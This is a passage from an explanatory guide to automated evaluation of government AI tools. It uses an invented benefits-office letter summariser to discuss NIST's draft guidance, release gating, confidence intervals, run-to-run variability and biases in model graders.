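Smith reports that NIST considers internet access an especially important setting because a model may look up the answers. The International Network, which built its guidance on the NIST draft, adds that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, so evaluators should record the provider as well as the model version. The network also advises starting with small trial runs and keeping every input and output along with the average score. Without those records, the benefits office could not tell whether the tool had misread a letter or the test harness had cut off the letter's last page.

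The last stage is analysis and reporting. NIST asks evaluators to state the uncertainty in their scores, share details of the evaluation and limit their claims to what they tested. For example, the office could defend the claim "The tool flagged 94% of the urgent letters in our March test set", but "The tool is 94% accurate" would also cover letters and tasks that nobody tested.

### What critics asked NIST to add

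Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates too much on capability and that NIST should make reliability a standard objective alongside accuracy. Reliability here covers whether a system behaves consistently, handles small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and fails without serious harm.

Two tools might each flag 94 of 100 urgent letters, with one missing the same six handwritten letters on every run and the other missing a different six each time. The office can work around the first tool's misses by sending handwritten letters straight to staff, but it can't work around the second tool's misses because they are unpredictable.

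To support their argument, the researchers tested 14 models across more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The study tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and newer models have since replaced those it used, so the gap may be different for a letter summariser today. Repeated runs are still cheap enough for the office to measure the gap in its own system.

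The study also found mistakes in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark. When the researchers used a subset without known grading errors, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers being marked wrong.

The civil rights groups had a more basic objection. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations wrote that even a well-executed evaluation can miss the most important harms if nobody considers civil rights when defining what to measure. NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. Staff audited the raw data and found some invented content and some faults in the prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The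 letter does not give a count of these failures, so it does not show how often automated scoring misses them.

The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for discrimination in high-stakes uses, a role for legal and compliance staff, and human review and field testing alongside benchmarks. They also wanted advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. Some of this goes beyond a document about automated benchmarks, but one of the tests they want is easy to automate, so the document's scope is no reason to leave it out. The benefits office could run the same letter through its system under names common in different ethnic groups and check whether the urgency flag changes.

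NIST doesn't appear to have finalized the draft by early December 2026, so there is no later version to check for changes or a reply. It said in January that it did not plan to publish the comments. The International Network's guidance, completed in July according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), still links to the January draft. NIST's list of CAISSI news doesn't include a final version either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. The newest item on the list, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announces a draft on a different kind of evaluation, numbered in a new series, SP 2400. A final version of AI 800-2 could also appear under a new number.

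Judging by the international network's guidance, the Princeton researchers' proposals seem to have made more progress than the civil rights groups'. The network, which includes the United States, recommends several trials per test item and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Its guidance does not cover evaluations of agents, but refers readers to the Princeton team's study for those. It also leaves out evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include much discrimination testing. The network does not present its guidance as a response to either set of proposals.

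### Blocking a release when a test fails

Once the benefits office has a test, it can make it part of its software release process. Suppose a developer rewrites the prompt that tells the model how to summarise letters. When the developer submits the change, a server starts a copy of the tool with the new prompt, runs the harness on the test letters and compares the scores with the limits. If a score fails, the server blocks the change from being merged into the live version. The developer can fix the problem, or an authorised person can override the block and record the reason. Programmers call this *continuous integration*, and they used it for ordinary software long before language models.

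Language models complicate automated testing because the same letter can produce a different summary each time. The International Network notes that outputs vary even when evaluators set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The same change might fail one test run and pass the next, and developers could get into the habit of rerunning the test until it passes. The office can reduce this problem by running each letter several times, applying the limit to the combined result and logging every attempt. It could also run a small set of letters after each change and save the full set for releases.

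If a test compares each version only with the last and allows a drop of up to half a percentage point, ten releases could lower the score by five points without a failure. A fixed minimum score limits the total decline. For a few kinds of case, such as letters that mention suicide in plain words, the office might block any version that misses even one.

Some changes never pass through this process. If the vendor replaces the model behind the tool, no test starts because nobody at the office has submitted a change. A nightly test would detect the difference, but only after the new model had started summarising letters. It would then be too late to block the release, so the office needs a way to switch the summaries off or return to the earlier model.

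Governments have published open-source software for building such tests. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a toolkit for evaluating language models and agents. Singapore has AI Verify, first built for conventional predictive models, and Moonshot, for language models.

| Tool | What it scores automatically | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Exact answers, text patterns and multiple-choice questions; open answers through a model grader; agents' results through custom code | Test cases, scoring method and limits |
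| Moonshot | Answers to ready-made benchmarks, using measures such as exact match and similarity to a reference text; responses to attack prompts | Choice of benchmarks and judgment of whether they suit the use |
| AI Verify | A predictive model's error rates for different groups, its performance on altered inputs and the influence of each input | Test data, choice of fairness measure and answers to a checklist on governance |

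Inspect would probably suit the benefits office best, because a developer could add the office's own letters and score the flag by exact match. Moonshot would be quicker for screening several models generally before a purchase. AI Verify is better suited to a model that predicts fraud from a table of claims data. According to the International Network, Inspect and Moonshot both come with many public benchmarks, and standard tools like these reduce coding errors and make results easier to reproduce. The network also advises evaluators to document what they expect each benchmark to measure, a step that is easy to skip when the benchmark is already installed.

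### Leaked test data and the AI Technology Evaluation

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that a model may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them online during the test. NIST uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to a test. NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider releasing solutions only on request, to make it harder for automated programs to collect them.

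Developers can cause a similar problem without leaking anything. Each time they adjust the prompt to fix a failure on a test letter, the prompt fits those particular letters a little better. The International Network calls failing to separate tuning data from final evaluation data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the data and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning.

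With 400 letters, the benefits office might use four for exploration and 300 for tuning, and hold out the other 96 for testing major releases. Tests that run after every change have to use letters from the 300, because developers see the results and respond to them. If half of the 96 are urgent, each urgent letter missed lowers the share caught by about two percentage points, so the office might want to hold out more. It also needs to replace the held-out letters from time to time, because developers learn a little about them each time they see the results.

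NIST now runs a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that holds out test data on behalf of other organisations. According to its road map of July 24 (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a task and an original dataset that others cannot access. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs in a closed environment so that no developer can train on the test data. NIST scores every model in the same way and publishes the results. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

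The programme began with three image-based tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* explains how they are scored. In a quantum-physics test, the model estimates the probability that an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny electronic device), two or none, and NIST compares the estimate with experts' labels. In a genomics test, the model checks whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly, and the score averages the rates of its two kinds of error. In a public-safety test, the model detects whether three video frames show evidence of an incident. The public-safety score weights misses and false alarms differently, as the benefits office's scoring rule might.

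NIST has posted scores for only one entry, "Example Model 1", and the name suggests that the scores may be illustrative. Its average error rate in the genomics test is 56%, which is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. A reader who didn't know that baseline might take 56% for a mediocre result on a hard task, so the office should work out what a trivial strategy, such as flagging every letter, would score on its own test.

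NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests and to protect the data well enough to accept sensitive government material. A benefits agency could then submit redacted letters and learn how leading models handle them. It would still have to test its own tool, with the vendor's prompt and its own scanners. NIST's *FAQs* warn that users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks while there are so few datasets. Running a test in a closed environment also does not make it valid. If staff had labelled the letters by key word, the labels would be just as wrong.

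### Testers and annotators in the ARIA pilot

In the AI Technology Evaluation, a model receives an image and returns an answer, which nobody then uses. NIST's pilot of another programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), involved people in the testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to its entry in NIST's *Search Publications*. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs and plan trips. These stood in for more serious risks, with a spoiler, for example, representing private or dangerous information.

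NIST tested the applications with preset prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with ordinary users who had a task to complete. Annotators then assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is meant to help organisations understand how their systems behave under varied conditions, and is not a certification programme.

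NIST's pilot report (2025) gives example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. NIST warns against comparing the applications because their tasks differed, but the scores for each one show how much the results depended on the method.

| Application | Preset prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
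| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Tests using only the preset prompts would have made the trip planner look about a quarter as risky as the red team found it. The meal planner did worst on the preset prompts, which included requests for recipes suitable for people with nut allergies and coeliac disease. A script can reliably include rare but dangerous cases that a few volunteers may never mention. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results, so a good result from one method does not cancel a bad one from another.

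This took seven annotators, who made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. That is far too much work to repeat after every change to a prompt. The benefits office might do something similar before launch and again after a major change, with caseworkers handling test letters on the real screen.

Human assessment was also uncertain. Before calibration, annotators gave 741 direct answers about whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them (15%) they could not tell. Annotators and users also sometimes differed. In ordinary use of the trip planner, the risk score was 3.06 based on annotators' labels but 1.67 based on users' own perceptions. The two groups answered different questions, but part of the gap may be that people planning a trip to an unfamiliar city cannot easily spot a false detail. A caseworker who has read only the summary would have similar difficulty.

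## How much a test score establishes

Suppose caseworkers check 200 of the invented tool's summaries and judge 168 of them, or 84%, acceptable. The benefits office requires more than 80% to be acceptable, an illustrative limit that Yorke found in British guidance. A harness that only compares the two percentages would pass the tool. But the office needs to know how the tool will perform on all the letters it will receive, and when the score is only four points above the limit, 200 letters are too few to show that more than 80% of all the summaries would be acceptable.

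### The margin around 84%

A different random sample of 200 letters would probably have given a slightly different score. This is *sampling error*, and statisticians express its size as a confidence interval. For a pass rate p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% interval is approximately

```
p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

With p = 0.84 and n = 200, the margin of error is ±0.051, so the interval runs from about 79% to 89%. If the office drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This interval includes rates both below and above 80%, so the test has not shown whether the tool meets the requirement. A tool with a true rate of exactly 80% would score 84% or more on about one sample in eleven.

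At a pass rate of 84%, the office would need about 320 letters to bring the lower end of the interval up to 80%. The number rises steeply as the pass rate gets closer to 80%, to about 1,400 letters at 82% and 5,900 at 81%. An office planning a test should allow for more, because a tool with a true rate of 84% will score below 84% about half the time. To give such a tool an 80% chance of passing, the office would need roughly 700 letters.

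The simple formula works badly when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, so analysts often use a variant called the Wilson interval. For example, the office's release test blocks any version that misses more than 5% of 200 urgent letters. A version that misses eight letters (4%) passes, but its Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 8%. To show that its true miss rate is below 5%, a version could miss no more than three letters.

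Official guidance does not always make clear how much a test score establishes. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* includes the sample result "Validation accuracy = 92%, exceeding the 90% target", without a confidence interval or the number of cases tested. That result would need about 700 cases to establish that accuracy exceeds 90%. By contrast, under *Statement 26* of the Australian government's standard, agencies should determine the statistical significance of their test results and consider the limitations.

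A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which letters were sampled. It assumes that the office chose letters at random from those the tool will handle, and that each letter is a separate piece of evidence. Twenty letters written from the same advice-centre template provide less evidence than twenty unrelated ones. The interval also assumes that every verdict is correct, so it doesn't account for mistakes by caseworkers or a model grader.

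### When a test finds no failures

For serious but rare failures, the office may hope to see none in testing. If n representative, independent tests produce no failures, the office can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. It follows because a tool that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n tests, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

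The office blocks any version of the tool that misses a letter mentioning suicide in plain words. If a version catches all 60 such letters in the test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 clean tests, or about 47,000 tests if one failed. That rate is worth worrying about because, at 4,000 letters a day, it would mean a failure every two or three days. But 30,000 letters is more than a week's post, and someone has to check that each result is clean. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours.

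*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to tests for harmful output. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more, at the usual 5% risk of error. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough to test for common harms.

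A benchmark of 520 prompts is far too small to test for rare harms. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a model produces some harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 or on 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no harmful response, the probability of the higher rate would fall only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of that rate relative to one half as large. For such rare harms, officials need some other kind of evidence, because a bigger benchmark would cost too much.

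How representative the test cases are matters as much as how many there are. A developer could easily generate 30,000 test letters by rewording 50 originals, but testing on them would provide little evidence of how the model handles a kind of letter missing from the 50. A model can also fail on a letter it has already handled correctly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually produced a harmful output for significantly more queries than a test with one or a few samples would suggest. It proposes estimating the small probability of a harmful output with fewer samples by steering the model towards such outputs and correcting for the steering. Steering usually requires access to a model's internal workings, which an agency that buys AI as a service will rarely have.

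### Two meanings of accuracy

The 84% score can describe how well the tool handles these 200 letters or how well it would handle all letters of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. NIST published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

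If the tool always gave the same output for the same letter, one run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly, at 84%. The interval of 79% to 89% would still apply to generalized accuracy, because another 200 letters might be easier or harder. Benchmark accuracy is often enough for developers checking whether a prompt change has broken anything, but the decision to launch depends on generalized accuracy.

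Evaluators can calculate the wrong margin of error if they don't separate benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that the simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models may also differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

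Keller and colleagues demonstrate a method called a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates how able each system is and how hard each question is. A simple version has the form

```
ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + u
```

Here p is the probability that a given system answers a given question correctly, a represents the system's ability, and u represents how easy the question is. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate value of a for each system but treats the values of u as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Using the logarithm of the odds on the left-hand side keeps p between 0 and 1 for any values of a and u. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model of this form to compare human and AI reviewers of scientific papers, with u standing for the paper under review.

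Suppose a version of the letter tool has a = 2. It succeeds 88% of the time on a letter of average difficulty (u = 0), 50% on a hard letter (u = −2), and 95% on an easier one (u = 1). To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages these probabilities over the bell curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 78%, below the 88% for an average letter, because hard letters lower the score more than easy ones raise it.

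Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 language models' results from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods. On GPQA-Diamond, its intervals were narrower than those from either a simple average or a method that averages several trials per question. An agency could therefore estimate accuracy more precisely from the same number of test cases.

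The model also provides information about the test itself. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. At the benefits office, a similar analysis might show that letters the caseworkers consider easy are hard for the tool. A letter that appears extremely difficult might also turn out to have the wrong label.

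An average score doesn't show how consistently models answer each question. A set of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task about reading simple tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the task about logical fallacies, results for the same question varied more, which makes failures harder to work around.

These gains depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which analysts can partly check against the data. The model also can't correct for a badly chosen set of letters. If the office tested only typed letters, its estimate of generalized accuracy would apply only to typed letters, however narrow the interval.

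### Eight setups with nearly the same accuracy

Even a precise average gives little information about which cases a system gets right. Yorke showed this using 1,200 questions MPs asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders on an academic project had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, do the same under eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose. Some included fuller topic descriptions or worked examples, some had the model reason before answering, and one allowed free-text answers.

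The eight configurations agreed with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. Yorke compared every pair of configurations on the same questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy after correcting for the number of comparisons. Eight configurations make 28 pairs, so without the correction, one or two pairs would probably look different by chance at the usual 5% level.

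Of the 1,199 questions with complete results, 291 (24.3%) received different labels from different configurations. For 215 of these, some configurations agreed with the human coders and others did not. In one, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five configurations filed this under law and crime, while three filed it under social welfare. Both labels are defensible, but an official counting questions about welfare would get a different total depending on which label was used.

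Some variation came from the model rather than the configuration. In September 2026, Yorke ran the default configuration five times with unchanged settings. Pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions (5.4%) changed label at least once, even though the temperature was zero. The other configurations each disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels.

All eight configurations gave the same label on 908 questions, but on 191 of those it differed from the human coders' label. The configurations all used the same model and could easily share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between eight people working separately.

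Dropping the disputed questions also makes the classifier look better. The default configuration's accuracy rises from 69.6% on all the questions to 79.0% on the 908 that remain, although no label has changed. The exclusions are uneven across topics and remove half the questions on public lands. At the benefits office, a vendor could raise its score in the same way by leaving "ambiguous" letters out of the test, which may be the ones where caseworkers most need help.

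The overall results were more stable than the individual labels. All eight configurations found the same five most common topics, though three reversed the order of the top two. Any of the eight would probably do for a rough account of what Parliament discussed, but the office's choice of configuration matters more to someone whose own letter is being labelled.

Yorke's figures come from one task and one model, which was already old by the time of the reruns. Current models might match the human coders' labels, or their own earlier labels, more often. The reruns came about five months after the main experiment, and Yorke had not fixed the exact model version, so some of the difference between configurations could reflect a change in the model. Yorke also lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight of the original 17 configurations.

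The human labels are also judgments, and nobody has established whether the model or the coders were right about the 191 questions. Some questions plainly belong under more than one topic. Yorke also sampled rare topics heavily, so the accuracy of about 70% does not describe performance on the normal mix of questions. These limitations do not undermine the narrower finding that configurations with nearly equal accuracy can treat many individual cases differently.

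When the office compares two versions of its tool, it should count the letters whose results changed as well as compare the total scores. Suppose the new version correctly summarizes eight letters that the old one got wrong, but gets four wrong that the old one got right. On a test of 200 letters, the score rises by two percentage points. But if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur by chance about 39% of the time. Someone should also read the four new incorrect summaries, because one of them might omit something as serious as an eviction.

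### Running the same case again

AI agents vary much more from run to run than Yorke's classifier did. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, gave five agents the same 50 professional tasks five times each. Depending on the agent, the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of the tasks. The researchers, who work for the technology company Centific, also examined public results from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Of the 180 passes on the first run, 68 did not hold across all five runs. These included 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model.

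The recorded pass was usually better than the agent's other attempts, as we would expect if luck contributed to it. Rerunning a test until it passes therefore overstates how well a tool works.

Researchers use two measures with similar names to score repeated runs. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k*, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to measure reliability, requires every attempt to succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding every time. A vendor's pass@5 score therefore reflects the best of five attempts at each task.

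In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The result is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0 if half succeed, and only 0.36 if four in five succeed. In an update of the Princeton study submitted to NIST, they tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that consistency was still low in all of them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

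Agents are commonly tested with five runs per configuration. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the instructions, time limit, model and other settings of an agent working on four scientific tasks. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task on some runs but not on others. Among serious attempts, 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46% from differences between configurations. By a standard formula, averaging five runs would raise the share from differences between configurations to about 81%. The researchers conclude that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart, though the estimate for any single configuration stays imprecise.

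Five runs can also give a misleading estimate of instability. When Sediqin and colleagues measured the agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds of reruns, 25% of tasks varied in the first round and 46% in the second. The second round used a subset of the tasks, but they calculate that a random subset should have contained far fewer unstable tasks.

Repeated runs do not replace new test cases. If the office ran each of its 200 letters five times and treated the 1,000 results as separate letters, the interval would be about 82% to 86%, and the tool would seem to meet the 80% requirement. That interval would be too narrow, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of letters. In the first round of reruns for Claude Sonnet 4.6, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation. If the office's results split the same way, the correct interval would be about 79% to 89%, almost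 the same as with one run.

Adding test cases improves reliability only up to a point. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a statistical mixed model with a term for the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The benchmarks ranked complete systems very reliably, with coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The coefficients for the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because changing the scaffold could change which model ranked higher. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the model coefficients by at most about 0.10. A public ranking of models is therefore weak evidence about a tool that runs one of those models inside a vendor's own software.

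Some failures recur every time a test is rerun. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, gave each task three attempts. On one class of task, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they made every decision correctly in all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on another class, where it solved the same share of tasks on all three attempts as on at least one. If the tool always misreads a letter, rerunning that letter will produce the same wrong answer, so repetition can measure consistency but cannot replace a correct label.

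Summarising a letter is simpler than most of these agents' tasks, and the office's tool may well be more consistent than they are. Inconsistency would still matter, because two tenants who send nearly identical letters about an eviction could get different treatment, and an average score would not reveal this.

### What to record as a result

An automated report that contains only "84%, pass" leaves out most of what an official needs. Yorke proposes a short assurance record covering the intended use, the exact configuration, the cases tested and excluded, changes in individual labels, and any properties left untested. Princeton University researchers asked NIST to recommend that reports include the variation in results between runs of each task, the worst outcomes, and the severity of failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate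 instead of combining them into one score, and setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

For the benefits office, a record along these lines might look like this, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Caseworkers judge more than 80% of summaries acceptable; limit set before the test |
| System | Versions of the tool and model, provider, prompt, settings and date |
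| Cases | 206 letters drawn at random from March's post; 6 excluded because the scans were unreadable |
| Score | 168 of 200 on the first run, or 84%; 95% interval 79% to 89% |
| Score if exclusions count as failures | 168 of 206, or 82% |
| Repeated runs | Over five runs, 150 letters passed every time, 32 sometimes and 18 never |
| Change from the last version | 8 summaries fixed, 4 spoiled |
| Labels | Names of the two caseworkers, how often they disagreed and who settled it |
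| Worst failures | 2 summaries that omitted an eviction date, attached in full |
| Not tested | Letters in languages other than English |

Software can fill in almost all of this. It can also compare the whole interval with the limit, and not only the score:

```
if lower_end > 0.80:
    result = "requirement met"
elif upper_end <= 0.80:
    result = "requirement not met"
else:
    result = "not settled: refer to official"
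```

The tool that scored 84% would get the third result. The official could order a larger test, launch the tool with restrictions, or accept the risk in writing. Before a larger test, the office should decide how many letters to include. If it adds letters in batches and stops as soon as the lower end passes 80%, a poor tool gets many chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

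## Using language models as graders

A larger test could settle whether the letter tool meets the 80% requirement, but someone has to judge every extra summary. Checking 2,000 of them at two minutes each would take a caseworker about 67 hours. A model grader could score them far more quickly, but the office would still need caseworkers to find out how good the grader's verdicts are.

### What goes in and what comes out

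*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the method, presents graders as a way to avoid the cost of human annotation without relying on older automatic measures, which miss differences in meaning. For the letter that mentions an eviction near the end, the grader's inputs and results might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Pass the summary only if it states every fact on the list and nothing that contradicts the letter |
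| Output to grade | The tool's three-sentence summary |
| Reference | The letter, with the caseworkers' list: new address, eviction, Friday |
| Score | Fail |
| Reason | The summary gives the new address but omits the eviction |

The caseworkers' list makes grading much easier, because the grader mostly has to check whether three facts appear in three sentences. Without the list, the grader would have to identify what matters in the letter, which is the job the tool has just done, and it could miss the eviction for the same reason the tool did. The office can also reuse the list for every later version of the tool, whereas a caseworker's verdict on one summary no longer applies when the summary changes.

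The reason a grader gives for its verdict helps people spot bad verdicts. If the grader fails a summary for omitting a date that is plainly there, a caseworker can overrule it in seconds. But a plausible reason doesn't prove the verdict is right.

Fine grading scales add less information than they seem to. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that the grades separated only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. If the average rises from 7 to 8, the answers may be no better. The benefits office would do better to have the grader mark each required fact as pass or fail.

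The same paper cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. An overall figure can hide large differences between tasks. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

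### Biases in graders' verdicts

Graders also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists several that earlier researchers had measured. Models rate their own outputs above other models' outputs, favour longer answers and answers with lists, and change their choice when the options appear in a different order.

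Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose between pairs of equally good answers. It chose the more elaborate answer in every pair that differed in length, and the formatted answer in every pair that differed in format. It also strongly favoured whichever answer came second. It penalised obvious padding, so it was biased towards answers that look substantial rather than towards length itself. Across 15 graders, the bias towards elaboration was strong in several cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. An agency that grades thousands of outputs every night will be tempted to use a cheap model.

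The grader's prompt can distort its verdicts too. Developers often include a few worked examples in the prompt, each with the correct verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a grader that judged a model's answers to questions about videos, varying the balance of "accept" and "reject" among four such examples. On one benchmark, NExT-QA, the grader accepted 82% of answers when three of the four examples were acceptances, about 27 percentage points above its average with the other example sets.

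The researchers also had people judge 200 of the answers, which stayed identical while the examples changed.

| Examples in the prompt | Grader accepted | People accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
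| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |

Examples that leaned towards acceptance inflated the score by almost 30 points, but examples that leaned towards rejection did not lower it. On a second benchmark, the score was inflated by 19.5 points. This error is a problem for an agency because it makes a system look better than it is.

In the second row, the grader's acceptance rate was within a percentage point of the human rate, but it got 82 of the 200 answers wrong. The answers it wrongly accepted happened to roughly offset those it wrongly rejected, so a team that compared only the averages would think the grader was excellent.

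The effect may be larger or smaller with other graders. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and only one of their example sets leaned towards acceptance. That set also had a different mix of question types. When they used a single example, prompts with an acceptance scored 5 to 7 points higher than prompts with a rejection, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Balancing the examples takes almost no effort, so the office should do it anyway.

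### Correcting a pass rate of 82%

Suppose the office's grader passes 82% of 2,000 summaries from a new version of the tool, so the version seems to meet the 80% minimum. To check the grader, caseworkers judge another 210 randomly chosen summaries without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers accept | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Caseworkers reject | 20 | 30 | 50 |

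The grader's *sensitivity*, the share of acceptable summaries that it passes, is 152/160, or 0.95. Its *specificity*, the share of unacceptable summaries that it fails, is 30/50, or 0.60, so it passes 40% of the unacceptable summaries.

Let t be the true pass rate, meaning the share of all summaries that caseworkers would accept. The summaries that the grader passes are a mixture of good ones that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

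```
observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)
```

Solving for t gives the correction:

```
t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
  = (0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1)
  = 0.42 / 0.55
  = 0.76
```

The corrected rate is about 76%, below the required 80%. A version that exactly met the requirement would score 84% with this grader. When the true rate is above about 89%, the grader's score is too low rather than too high, because the 5% of good summaries it fails then outnumber the bad ones it passes.

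*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to correct estimates based on imperfect tests. An agency that reports a model grader's score should also publish the four counts in the table above, so that readers can make the correction themselves.

### The uncertainty in the corrected rate

The office has only estimated the grader's error rates, and its figure for specificity rests on just 50 summaries. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as follows, with r for the observed rate, s₁ for sensitivity and s₀ for specificity:

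```
            r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁
variance = ────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                              (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²
```

Here n is the number of summaries that only the grader scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers that caseworkers accepted and rejected. With the office's figures, the 95% margin is about ±8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 84%. Grading a million more summaries would shrink the margin only from 8.1 points to 7.5, because n affects just the first term.

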